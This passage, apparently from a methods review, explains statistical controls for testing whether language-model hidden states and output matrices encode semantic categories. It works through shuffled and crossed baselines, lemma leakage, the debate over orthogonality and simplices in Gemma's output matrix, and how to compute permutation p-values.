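The part of interest, θ(XY), therefore shrinks as the confounder and the label become more closely related. If frequency and category correlate at 0.8, only 36% of it is left. If every animal is common and every tool is rare, shuffling within strata always returns the real split, so the advantage is zero whatever the hidden states contain. A small advantage in such data is weak evidence about meaning, and using a different word list is the better remedy.

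Strata can also be positions in a model's written reasoning, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. The researchers copied each hidden state into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately, and counted the state as successful if the answer was correct. States from earlier positions succeed more often than those from later ones, so one of the controls described above shuffles the outcomes within each position.

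Control probes trained on the shuffled outcomes averaged 0.552 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.532 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where guessing gives 0.5. The main probes averaged 0.836 and 0.796, so position accounted for little of their success. With one fixed random label per position, the control probes reached 0.615 and 0.599. Probes can therefore read more about position from the hidden states than is useful for predicting the outcome.

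This control matches on position but not on the question. If some questions have many more successful states than others, a probe that detects easy questions can still outperform it.

**Crossing the categories** puts equal numbers of animals and tools in every arbitrary group. In the running example, this leaves the 18 splits with two animals and two tools on each side. Their average error of 7.85 gives a semantic advantage of 6.96, compared with 6.14 against all arbitrary splits. Because crossing excludes the real split, crossed splits are a benchmark for effect size, and the usual permutation test needs the full set of shuffles.

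### Why crossed groups can score 0%

As in the running example, a nearest-centroid classifier can fall below chance on crossed groups if a researcher leaves out one word at a time. In the extreme case, every animal has the hidden state +1 and every tool has −1. Groups A and B each contain two animals and two tools, so both centroids are 0. Nothing distinguishes the groups, so a classifier that picks the nearer centroid should score 50%.

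If we leave out an animal from group A, one animal and two tools remain, and their centroid is (1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −1/3. Group B's centroid is still 0. The left-out animal, at +1, is 1.33 from its own group's centroid and 1 from group B's, so the classifier puts it in group B. All eight words are misclassified in the same way, so the score is 0%.

On the real split, the same classifier scores 100%, so it appears to do 100 points better than on the crossed split, when its advantage over a fair baseline would be 50. The prediction test has the same problem in a milder form. In the crossed split, each word is 4/3 away from the centroid of the other words in its group, which gives a squared error of 1.78, whereas predicting 0 for every word would give 1.

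*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in brain imaging. In its example, a person sees conditions A and B once in each of four runs, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. The brain signal depends only on the order. It is 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for whichever comes second. A classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets every trial wrong. A t-test, the standard comparison of two averages, finds no difference between A and B, so this conventional check misses the problem.

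They fix this by leaving out two runs at a time, one for each order, which gives exactly 50%. Choosing the order at random in each run works less well, because the average over many experiments is 50% but any single experiment gives 0% (three times in eight), 75% (half the time) or 100% (one time in eight).

For word lists, the equivalent is to hold out one animal and one tool from each group. Each training group then still has equal numbers of both, and in the +1 and −1 example both centroids stay at 0, so the classifier can only guess. The correction also works in the running example, where the hidden states vary. Leaving out one word at a time gave an average accuracy of 14% on the crossed splits there, but holding out four words in this way gives an average of exactly 50% over all 18 splits, counting ties as half right. This is because, for any held-out pair of animals, another crossed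 split has the same training words but swaps the two animals, and each animal is classified correctly in only one of the two splits.

The real split has to follow the same scheme, with two animals and two tools held out together. It still scores 100%, but its advantage falls from 86 points to 50.

Holding out four of eight words leaves only four for training, but there is a correction that removes fewer. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) studied a related bias that comes from the labels alone in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Leaving out an item from one class puts the other class in a slight majority in the training set, and many classifiers favour the majority class. On random data, logistic regression averaged 0.23 where a fair test would give 0.5, though random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers averaged 0.48. The researchers correct this by also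 dropping one random training item from the opposite class.

That correction is not quite enough for crossed groups. If the held-out word is an animal from group A and the dropped word is a tool from group B, the two centroids move to −1/3 and +1/3, and the classifier is wrong again. If the dropped word is an animal, both centroids move to −1/3 and the classifier is at chance. Dropping a random word from the other group raises the score from 0% to 25%. Always dropping a word of the same kind raises it to 50%. It also leaves six words for training instead of four.

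The bias weakens as the groups grow. With 20 animals and 20 tools, leaving out one word moves its group's centroid by only 1/19, or about 0.05, and ordinary variation between words can outweigh that. Görgen and colleagues recommend finding such problems by running the whole analysis on the design itself. Here, this means replacing each hidden state with +1 or −1, scoring a crossed split, and checking that the result is 50% before using the model.

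### Near-copies across the split

A test score can also fall below chance when test items have near-copies in the training data with the opposite label. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect when a passage contradicts what the model has learned. Each passage came as a pair of versions, one with the original answer and one with a different answer swapped in. When Yen assigned the versions to training and test data separately, many test items had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training data, and accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%. Keeping each pair together raised it to 56%.

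Forms of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", usually raise the score instead, because they share a label. The usual safeguard is to split by lemma, the dictionary form that the variants share. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) does this for pairs of related words, such as a body and its parts. If "body" and "leg" are in the training set, then "body", "bodies", "leg" and "legs" can't appear in the test set. This requires discarding pairs with one word on each side of the split.

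The leak may get worse as a model trains. Papadimitriou and Prince looked for the pairs of words whose vectors moved closest together after the first 20,000 of Pythia's roughly 142,000 training steps. Most of the pairs were a rare, technical noun and its plural.

### A worked case: 35 categories in Pythia

He and colleagues combined several of these controls in an October 2026 study. Besides the hidden states described earlier, they examined Pythia's output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each vocabulary token, and that row is the same in every sentence. The model scores a possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state by that token's row, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. The category probes use these rows rather than the hidden states, so they show how the model organises its possible outputs.

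He and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a large dictionary-like database. They used the 35 of its 45 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, that had at least 20 suitable tokens. For each category, they trained a linear probe on two thirds of the vocabulary to separate members from non-members, then tested it on the remaining third. Their score averages the accuracy on members and non-members, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-160M, the median score across categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end of training.

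Surface properties could explain some of that. The members were all whole words of at least three letters, whereas the rest of the vocabulary included punctuation, digits and fragments. He and colleagues therefore ran three controls:

- A probe that saw only surface properties: frequency, length, row norm, whether the token begins with a space, and its general type.
- Matched random sets, which replaced each category with tokens from the same bins of those properties, relaxing the match when a bin was empty.
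- Shuffled labels within the same bins.

Each category had 20 random sets and 20 shuffles, with the draws repeated at each of 32 points in training. The surface probe predicted some categories well early on, but from step 512 the real probes had a higher median accuracy. By then, the real probes' accuracy also exceeded the 95th percentile of both sets of draws for 33 of the 35 categories, and by step 1,000 it did so for all of them.

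The margins were 0.170 at step 512 and 0.272 at the end of training. For each category, He and colleagues used the higher of the two 95th percentiles as the threshold. They then subtracted the median threshold from the median accuracy. The semantic advantage would be larger because it subtracts the mean of the arbitrary scores instead. The final median threshold works out to about 0.60, and a baseline of 0.5 would have given a final margin of 0.374.

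With only 20 draws, the 95th percentile lies between the two highest scores, so one unusual draw can move it. The frequency match was only approximate, because it used counts from a separate sample of text rather than from Pythia's training data.

In the most instructive control, He and colleagues repeated the probes with all forms of a word on the same side of the train-test split. In the original split, 1,199 of the 3,249 category members in the test data (37%) had another form of the same word in the training data. With the new split, the final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841, and 34 of the 35 categories still became readable by step 1,000. The exception was WordNet's category of nouns for relations, whose 24 tokens came from only 14 lemmas. It stayed at 0.500 throughout training, so the probe's earlier success on it had come entirely from recognising other forms of the same words.

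Splitting by lemma left accuracy almost unchanged at steps 256 and 512 but lowered it by about 0.04 at the end of training. That fits Papadimitriou and Prince's finding that forms of the same word move closer together late in training. The earlier margin of 0.170 is therefore probably sound, while the final margin of 0.272 is somewhat too large. He et al. didn't rerun the random sets and shuffles with the new split, but the final margin would be about 0.24 against the old threshold.

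## Do patterns found in real categories also appear in nonsense ones?

Arbitrary groups sometimes reproduce a pattern in full because the calculation produces it whatever the words mean. For example, the prize-winning paper *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported that categories in Google's Gemma-2B form simple geometric shapes, with subcategories branching off at right angles. Critics found the same patterns in lists of unrelated words. Park and colleagues responded with a stricter control, and part of their result held up.

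### The two claims

The study concerns the output matrix rather than the hidden states. He and colleagues examined this matrix in Pythia. In Gemma-2B, it has a row of 2,048 numbers for each of about 256,000 tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method also can't handle names that take several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

The claim about right angles, or orthogonality, starts from one vector per category. Write v(animal) and v(mammal) for two of them. The step from the category to the subcategory is v(mammal) − v(animal), and Park and colleagues predict that it is orthogonal to the category's own vector:

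v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

They reason that adding v(animal) to the final hidden state should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. If the step towards mammals pointed partly along v(animal), adding v(animal) would also shift the balance between mammals and other animals.

The other claim is that the subcategories of a category form a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. Suppose the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line. Moving along that line could not make fish more likely without also changing the relative probabilities of mammal and bird. The three vectors must therefore form a triangle if the model can set all three probabilities freely.

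### Whitening and the category vectors

Angles between the raw rows have no fixed meaning. You can stretch the space of the rows, make the opposite change to the hidden states, and leave every prediction of the model the same. Park and colleagues choose a particular stretching called whitening, which spreads the vocabulary equally in every direction:

g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − m)

Here γ(y) is the row for token y, m is the average row, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the rows vary in each direction. If the rows had a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 2 in another, whitening would divide by 10 along the first and by 2 along the second. After whitening, the variance is 1 in all 2,048 directions, so the average squared length of a token's vector is 2,048.

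For each category, Park and colleagues then look for a direction in which its words have a high average and vary little around it. The category vector is the part of the words' average that lies in this direction. If the words varied equally in all directions, it would be their average, or centroid. The plain average gave noisier results on Gemma, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow, and they use it too when they explain their controls.

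The orthogonality depends on whitening. When only the average row was subtracted, the cosines between category vectors and steps were no longer close to zero. Whitening also removes some information about meaning. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) used the token vectors of Gemma-3 models to place 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind to cruel. Correlations with human ratings of the same words ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales, and whitening lowered them by about 20% on average.

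### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet and kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. They fitted each category vector on 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. They scored each word by its projection onto the vector. A member of the category is expected to score 1, and any other word 0.

Held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the held-out members' score also fell to about 0. The shuffle preserved the size of every category and the overlaps between categories, so neither can explain the original high score. This part of the study tests whether a pattern carries over to held-out members, using arbitrary groups as a baseline. The dispute is mostly about the geometric claims based on this result.

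### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained matrix

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the same method to word lists where they thought the patterns should not appear. An earlier account of the experiments, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, gives sample words. One list has six emotions, with "bliss" and "mirth" under joy and "anguish" and "melancholy" under sadness. Another has five nonsense categories of roughly 100 words each, the first of which begins "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus", "submarine".

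The nonsense categories formed simplices like the animal ones and showed the same right angles. The critics also replaced Gemma's output matrix with a random one. The animal categories still produced both patterns, although the vectors no longer held any information about animals.

The emotion result is weaker evidence against Park and colleagues' theory than the results from the nonsense lists and the untrained matrix. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and objected that the joy words lay at right angles to the sadness vector. But the theory predicts a score of 0 for every word outside a category, and "bliss" is outside the sadness category just as "toaster" is.

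Golechha and colleagues explain their results by whitening and the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√2048 = 0.02, so almost any two are nearly orthogonal. This can't fully explain why the step from a category to its subcategory is orthogonal to the category's vector. If v(animal) and v(mammal) were unrelated vectors of equal length, the step from one to the other would make an angle of 135° with v(animal), a cosine of −0.71. An angle of 90° requires the two vectors to be related, and they are related because every word on the mammal list is also on the animal list.

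### Why nested lists produce right angles

Suppose the word vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Take any group G and any subset S of it, and write |G| and |S| for their numbers of words. In the dot product of the two averages, only the shared words contribute. There are |S| of them, and each adds 1/|G| × 1/|S|, for a total of 1/|G|. The dot product of mean(G) with itself is |G| × 1/|G|², which is also 1/|G|. Therefore

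mean(G) · (mean(S) − mean(G)) = 1/|G| − 1/|G| = 0

An appendix to the final version of Park and colleagues' paper, published in 2025, derives the same result for random vectors. Its example uses a subset containing "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a group that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Both terms in the dot product are 1/6 and cancel, so the step from the group's vector to the subset's is exactly orthogonal to the group's vector.

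The theorem's other relations also hold for arbitrary lists. For two subsets S and T of the same list G, mean(G) · (mean(S) − mean(T)) is again 1/|G| − 1/|G| = 0. In a chain of three nested lists, the step from the largest to the middle is orthogonal to the step from the middle to the smallest.

Golechha and colleagues' proof requires a category vector to be the average of its members' vectors, but the toy example they use to illustrate it, a vocabulary of six letters, uses the sum. For a category of three letters and a subcategory of one, the dot product that should be zero is then 1 − 3 = −2. With averages it is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, and their conclusion holds.

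Simplices are even easier to produce. The averages of groups that share no words are orthogonal to one another, so three of them can't lie on a line and four can't lie in a plane. If every group has n words, every pair of averages is √(2/n) apart, so even nonsense categories form a regular simplex.

In a plot, the words would even gather at the corners that represent their groups. If the word vectors are orthonormal, projecting one onto the space spanned by the group averages puts it exactly on its own group's average, provided the average included that word. Park and colleagues plotted animal subcategories using vectors fitted on the full word lists, so the plotted words had also determined the corners.

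Gemma's 256,000 vectors can't all be orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions, but random sets of them come close enough for the same patterns to appear.

### Breaking the overlap

In response, Park and colleagues added controls to the orthogonality test. They shuffled the vectors among the tokens but kept the word lists the same. The right angles remained, as the proof predicts. They then fitted each category on a random 70% of its words, drawn separately, so the mammal sample was no longer a subset of the animal sample.

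| Token vectors | Cosine, full nested lists | Cosine, separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Shuffled | Close to 0 | About −0.2 |

To see why the shuffled cosine moves, take the extreme case in which G and S are arbitrary sets of 10 words with none in common. The dot product of their averages is now 0, while that of mean(G) with itself is still 1/10. The lengths of mean(G) and of the step are √(1/10) = 0.316 and √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.447, so

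cosine = (0 − 0.1) / (0.316 × 0.447) = −0.71

Park and colleagues' samples overlap, because each word in the mammal sample has a 70% chance of also being in the animal sample. For orthonormal vectors and a category with r times as many words as its subcategory, the expected cosine is about −0.3 / √(r − 0.4). That gives −0.24 for a category twice as large, −0.19 for one three times as large and −0.10 for one ten times as large. The reported −0.2 is therefore roughly what we would expect for shuffled vectors. The cosines for the real vectors stay close to 0, which this arithmetic alone does not explain.

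Park and colleagues also compared each subcategory with a random parent category, which moved the cosine far from 0 even with the full lists. They took this as evidence that the orthogonality was not a by-product of high dimensions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) consider the contrast largely trivial. A random parent's dot product with the subcategory is close to 0, but its dot product with itself is not, so subtracting the second from the first gives a negative number. This is the same calculation as for the two sets of 10 words.

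### What survives of the orthogonality claim

The words used to form the animal vector have an average score of 1 on it. The step to mammals is orthogonal to that vector exactly when the words in the mammal sample also average 1. If none of those mammals had been used to form the animal vector, orthogonality would mean that new mammals scored as highly on it, on average, as the words used to form it.

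The surviving result is therefore a form of carry-over, and it overlaps heavily with the earlier test on held-out words. It also shows that subcategories score evenly. If the animal vector pointed more towards mammals than towards other animals, mammals would score above 1, fish or insects would score below 1, and neither step would be orthogonal.

The 70% samples make this test lenient, because on average 70% of the words in the mammal sample also helped to form the animal vector. If those words scored 1 and the remaining words only 0.5, the average would still be 0.85. Completely separate samples would show whether new mammals score lower.

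A high score also doesn't require a tight cluster. Suppose a category has 500 words whose vectors have length 1 and an average cosine of only 0.02 between them. A new member's dot product with the category's average vector is 0.02, and the average vector's dot product with itself is (1 + 499 × 0.02) / 500 = 0.022, so the new member scores 0.02 / 0.022 = 0.91. Most word vectors can therefore be nearly orthogonal, as Golechha and colleagues say, while the words of a real category still share a direction that becomes visible when many of them are averaged.

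Near-copies may account for some of the carry-over, as they did in He and colleagues' probes on Pythia. Park and colleagues' lists include plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, so "dog" can be in the animal sample while "dogs" is only in the mammal sample. The shuffle can't detect this effect because it gives the two forms unrelated vectors. Splitting the words by lemma would show how much of the orthogonality depends on these near-copies. The shuffle also doesn't match words on frequency or length.

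In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) also found near-orthogonality in Gemma with separate 70% samples. They reproduced it using a model based on which words occur near each other.

Park and colleagues' intervention test has no such protection against overlap, because its vectors came from the full lists. They scaled the direction from plant to animal to length 1 and added it to the final hidden state. The log-odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.13 on average, while those of a reptile word against a mammal word fell by only 0.06.

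Arbitrary groups would behave much the same way. Suppose two groups of 100 words have orthogonal vectors, each with a squared length of 2,048, and the direction is the difference between the groups' averages. The log-odds between the groups then change by √2048 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 6.4, while those between any two words in the same group do not change. The reported pattern therefore needs a comparison with shuffled vectors on new words before it can count as evidence about animals and plants.

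### What survives of the simplex claim

Park and colleagues described simple categories as simplices in the abstract of their first version. The final abstract makes a weaker claim, that they are polytopes, a broader class of shapes with flat sides. The result on simplices is in an appendix. The paper defines a category's polytope as the shape whose corners come from its members' vectors, so any set of members has one. The paper acknowledges that this includes an arbitrary set such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running".

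Finding a simplex is therefore not evidence that a model encodes a category's meaning, but the distances between the corners could be. Park and colleagues compared the vectors of sibling categories, such as birds and mammals. In Gemma, siblings had similar vectors, and categories close together in WordNet generally had more similar vectors than distant ones. After shuffling, the similarity between siblings fell to about 0.

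I think this is the strongest evidence in the paper that the output matrix reflects WordNet's hierarchy. Siblings need not share any words, and the shuffle preserves any overlap between them. The similarity between a category and its subcategory is less informative because it remains after shuffling. For orthonormal word vectors, the cosine between a category G and its subcategory S is √(|S|/|G|), or 0.71 when S contains half of G's words.

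### Choosing a control that breaks the link

A shuffle removes meaning but keeps every overlap between the word lists. When overlap alone produces the pattern, as with the full nested lists, the real and shuffled results agree even if the real vectors encode the category. A random parent removes both the overlap and the semantic relation, so the results differ even if the vectors encode nothing. To isolate meaning, researchers have to break the overlap in both the real and the arbitrary measurement, then compare the two.

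For animals and mammals, this means dividing the mammal words by lemma, fitting the mammal vector on one part, and fitting the animal vector on the other part plus the non-mammal animal words. The shuffled comparison uses the same lists. Its expected cosine for orthonormal vectors is −√(|S| / (|S| + |G|)), where |S| and |G| now count the words in the two separate samples. With 50 mammal words and 150 animal words, this baseline is −0.5.

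## How is the paired test run across exemplars and category pairs?

The paired test scores the same words in their semantic groups and in arbitrary ones, then takes the difference between the two scores. In a large test, such as one with 20,000 tokens, 100 words and 45 category pairs, a researcher also has to work out how much independent evidence the data contain, because treating every token or every pair as independent can make a chance result look significant.

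### The procedure

Take ten categories of 10 words each, and start with animals and tools.

1. Choose the layer, the score and the number of re-splits before looking at any results.
2. Score each of the 20 words under the semantic split. In the prediction test, a word's score is the negative of its squared error.
3. Divide the same 20 words at random into two new groups of 10, matched on surface properties where necessary. Do this 1,000 times.
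4. Score every word under each re-split in exactly the same way. If the score comes from a probe, train a new one for each re-split, with the same settings and the same scheme for holding out words.
5. Subtract each word's mean score over the re-splits from its score under the semantic split.
6. Average the 20 differences. The result is the semantic advantage for animals and tools.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other 44 category pairs, and average the 45 results.

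In symbols, write s(i, p) for the score of word i under the semantic split of pair p, and a(i, p) for its mean score over the re-splits. The differences for a word, a pair and the whole study are

d(i, p) = s(i, p) − a(i, p)

D(p) = mean of d(i, p) over the words in pair p

D = mean of D(p) over all pairs

Each word has one difference for every pair that includes its category, so "horse" has nine.

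There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of the 20 words, but this counts each split twice, so there are 92,378 distinct splits. In 31,752 of them, each group has five animals and five tools (252 choices of animals times 252 choices of tools, halved for the same reason). About a third of random re-splits are therefore fully crossed.

In the eight-word example, step 5 gives these results for each word:

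| Words | Error, semantic split | Mean error, other 34 splits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse, sheep, hammer, chisel | 0.00 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| dog, drill | 1.78 | 2.43 | 0.65 |
| cow, saw | 1.78 | 12.89 | 11.11 |

The eight differences average 6.14, the semantic advantage calculated earlier. Category pairs whose hidden states vary more tend to have larger differences, so it helps to also report the advantage as a share of the arbitrary error. Here that share is 6.14 / 7.03, an 87% reduction in error.

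### What pairing removes

Some words are hard to predict under any grouping. Suppose the hidden states had a second coordinate, equal to 3 for "saw", perhaps because it is also a verb, and 0 for the other seven words. The prediction for "saw" doesn't use "saw" itself, so this coordinate adds 3² = 9 to the word's squared error in all 35 splits. It also shifts the centroid used to predict each of the three words grouped with "saw", which adds 1 to each of their squared errors. The total error rises by 12 in every split, so the subtraction cancels the increase.

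If the arbitrary groups contained different words, such oddities would not cancel. The researcher would have to average them out over many words.

Even with pairing, the gain varies from word to word. "Cow" and "dog" have the same error under the semantic split, but "cow" gains 11.11 and "dog" only 0.65, because "cow" lies further from the tools. This variation determines how precisely a study can estimate the average gain.

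### Words, not tokens, are the unit of analysis

Collecting hidden states takes little compute, so a study may use hundreds of sentences for each word. Suppose a probe is 1 point more accurate on the semantic split than on the arbitrary ones, measured over 20,000 tokens. Each token is scored right or wrong, so the gain for a single token has a standard deviation of about 50 points. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average gain would be 50 / √20,000 ≈ 0.35 points. The gain would be 2.8 standard errors above zero (z = 2.8), which most researchers would call significant.

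Now suppose the tokens come from only 40 words, with 500 tokens each, and the average gains of those words have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is then 10 / √40 = 1.58 points, and z falls to 0.6. The 20,000 tokens contain only as much information about the gain as 1,000 independent tokens would. Using ten times as many sentences per word would lower the standard error only to about 1.55, because most of the error comes from differences between words.

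Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the same problem with an imaginary trial of two cat-food recipes. An expert records 56 meals over 28 days, and a standard test that treats every meal as independent gives p = 0.09. But the meals come from only seven cats, so they provide much less evidence about cats in general than meals from 56 different cats would.

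Repeated train-test splits create a similar illusion. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 16 of the 20 words, tests it on the other four, and repeats this with 100 random choices of test words. The 100 scores overlap heavily because they all come from the same 20 words. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose a correction. For J repetitions with n₁ training items and n₂ test items, they replace the usual factor of 1/J in the variance of the average with

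1/J + n₂/n₁

In this example, the factor rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 4/16 = 0.26. This makes the standard error 5.1 times larger, so a t-statistic of 5 (the average divided by its estimated standard error) falls to about 1.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on a letter-recognition task with 300 examples at a time. At a threshold meant to give 10% false positives, the uncorrected test gave far more, while the corrected test was usually close to 10% or slightly below. Their formula assumes that the score on a test item depends on how many training items there are but not on which ones. This assumption is doubtful with 16 training words, because replacing one word can move a centroid noticeably.

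A permutation test avoids this assumption by repeating all the train-test splits for every reassignment of the labels. It also accounts for the slight dependence between the words' own differences. "Dog" helps to predict "horse", "cow" and "sheep", so an unusual hidden state for "dog" affects the errors for all four words.

### P-values from re-splits

For one category pair, the p-value depends on where the semantic split ranks among the re-splits. If b of the m re-splits score at least as well as the semantic one, then

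p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The added 1 counts the semantic split itself, which is one of the possible splits. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula becomes a simple proportion when the draws include the real labelling.

Many researchers use b/m instead, which can give a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this also produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The error matters more when a study runs many tests. In their genetics example, 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each give about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has an effect. Correcting for multiple testing can't remove these, because zero is below every threshold. A study of 45 category pairs at 32 layers has 1,440 tests, so with the same number of permutations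 it would produce one or two such zeros by chance.

The number of draws limits how small the p-value can be. With 1,000 draws, the minimum is 1/1,001. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 45 pairs, each test must reach p ≤ 0.05/45 ≈ 0.0011, which requires at least 899 draws.

He and colleagues drew 20 matched random sets for each category in Pythia, so a category that beat all 20 would have p = 1/21 = 0.048. A category that beat all but one would have p = 2/21 = 0.095, yet it could still pass their 95th-percentile threshold. This weakens the result for any one category but not the overall finding. Even if each category had a 9.5% chance of passing by luck, we would expect only about three of the 35 to pass, and all 35 did by step 1,000.

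The number of possible splits also limits how small the p-value can be. The semantic split in the eight-word example is the best of 35, so its p-value is 1/35 = 0.029, the smallest possible for any effect size. That is low enough for a single test at the 5% level, but not for two tests with a Bonferroni correction.

Drawing more re-splits doesn't help. If a researcher draws 1,000 times from the 35 splits, allowing repeats, the semantic split will come up about 29 times. Each of these draws counts as a tie, so the p-value is about 30/1,001 = 0.030. If the researcher counts only re-splits that score strictly better, the formula gives 1/1,001, which is almost 30 times too small. With so few words, listing every split is easier and more accurate.

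### Category pairs share categories

Ten categories give 45 pairs, but the results for these pairs are not independent. The animals-tools pair shares a category with 16 other pairs, eight that include animals and eight that include tools. If the animal words have unusually similar hidden states, all nine pairs with animals will show a larger advantage.

Political scientists have the same problem with pairs of countries. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of a new leader who changes one country's relations with all the others. An analysis that treats each relationship as separate evidence counts one event many times. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) therefore assumes independence only between pairs that share no country.

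Suppose two category pairs that share a category have a correlation of 0.25, and pairs that don't are uncorrelated. The variance of the average over all 45 pairs is then larger than it would be for independent pairs by a factor of

1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5

The standard error grows by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.24, so a t of 3 falls to 1.3. The 45 pairs provide only as much information as nine independent ones. With 20 categories and the same correlation, 190 pairs would provide as much as 19 independent ones. The evidence grows roughly in proportion to the number of categories, though the number of pairs grows much faster.

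The correlation reaches its maximum of 0.5 when each pair's advantage is the sum of independent contributions from its two categories, with no other noise. The variance is then nine times as large, so a t of 3 becomes 1.

### Relabelling all the words at once

One valid test shuffles the category labels across all 100 words at once, recomputes all 45 semantic advantages, and averages them. Repeating this many times shows what averages to expect when the labels are unrelated to the hidden states. The p-value formula is the same, except that b is now the number of shuffles whose average is at least as high as the average with the real labels.

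After a shuffle, the label "animal" belongs to ten random words, and the same ten words appear in all nine pairs with that label. If those words happen to be similar, all nine advantages rise together, as they would with real categories. Shuffling each pair separately would lose this dependence between pairs. Separate shuffles still give a valid p-value for each pair, and a Bonferroni correction of those p-values is valid however the pairs are related. But a researcher can't combine the p-values into an overall one as if they were independent.

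With 1,000 shuffles, 45 category pairs and 1,000 re-splits per pair, the test needs 45 million scores, which can be slow to compute. For the prediction test, the formula for the average error over all splits replaces the 1,000 re-splits. For a probe, the researcher can use perhaps 20 re-splits per pair, as long as the real and shuffled labels get the same number.

The test assumes that the words are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels makes no systematic difference if the null hypothesis is true. A difference in word frequency between categories breaks this assumption, so some word lists need to be shuffled within strata. It can also fail when the researcher asks a different question about the same words, such as whether animals form a tighter cluster than tools. Shuffled groups contain both animals and tools, so they are more spread out than either category and don't show how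 much two equally tight categories would differ by chance.

In *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth*, Ehara (2026) studies this problem for pairs of single words. The test compares how widely each word's hidden states spread across sentences. Before shuffling, Ehara reflects one word's hidden states so that both words have the same average direction. The reflection doesn't change either word's spread. Among 300 pairs of words with almost equal spread, the ordinary shuffle found a difference in 12 pairs at the 1% level, and the corrected shuffle found one in 8. In another experiment at the 5% level, both methods' false positive rates stayed below 5%. The reasoning behind the correction is sound, but these results don't show that the ordinary shuffle's error is large in practice.

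### Claims about these categories and about categories in general

Suppose the hidden states group the words of only one of the ten categories, animals. Each of the nine pairs with animals has an advantage of 10, and the other 36 have none. The average is 2, and an ordinary t-test on the 45 pairs gives t = 3.3. A test that relabels the words would probably also reject its null hypothesis, and correctly, because the labels carry information about these hidden states. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model's hidden states group words by category in general, since nine of the ten categories show no such grouping.

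Psychologists have debated this kind of inference since Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. As Barr and colleagues explain, experimenters already allowed for differences between participants, but they treated words as a fixed effect, as if the words in the experiment were the only ones of interest. Clark argued that words have their own peculiarities, so a result for one list may not hold for another, and researchers should treat words as a random effect, a sample from a larger population.

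Clark recommended a statistic called min-F′, which combines a test across participants (F₁) with a test across words (F₂):

min-F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

F measures an effect relative to the variation around it, so larger values are stronger evidence. Suppose F₁ = 8 and F₂ = 6, each with 20 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of participants or words. Both exceed the 5% cut-off of 4.35. But min-F′, which combines them, is (8 × 6)/(8 + 6) = 3.43, below its cut-off of about 4.1. Each test accounts for one source of variation and ignores the other, so both can be significant when the combined evidence is not.

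Despite this, psychologists commonly accepted a result if F₁ and F₂ were both significant. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected that Clark had never recommended this. They also argued that the test across participants is often sufficient, particularly when the experimenter has matched the words or used every word in every condition. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that either test alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases, but that min-F′ was too cautious when words differed little.

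The paired test resembles the designs that Raaijmakers and colleagues had in mind, because the same words appear in the semantic and arbitrary groups. This removes differences in how difficult the words are, but not differences in how much each word gains from semantic grouping. If "cow" gains 17 times as much as "dog", another list of animals could have a quite different average gain. *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) covers a related case, where only some of the words show the effect.

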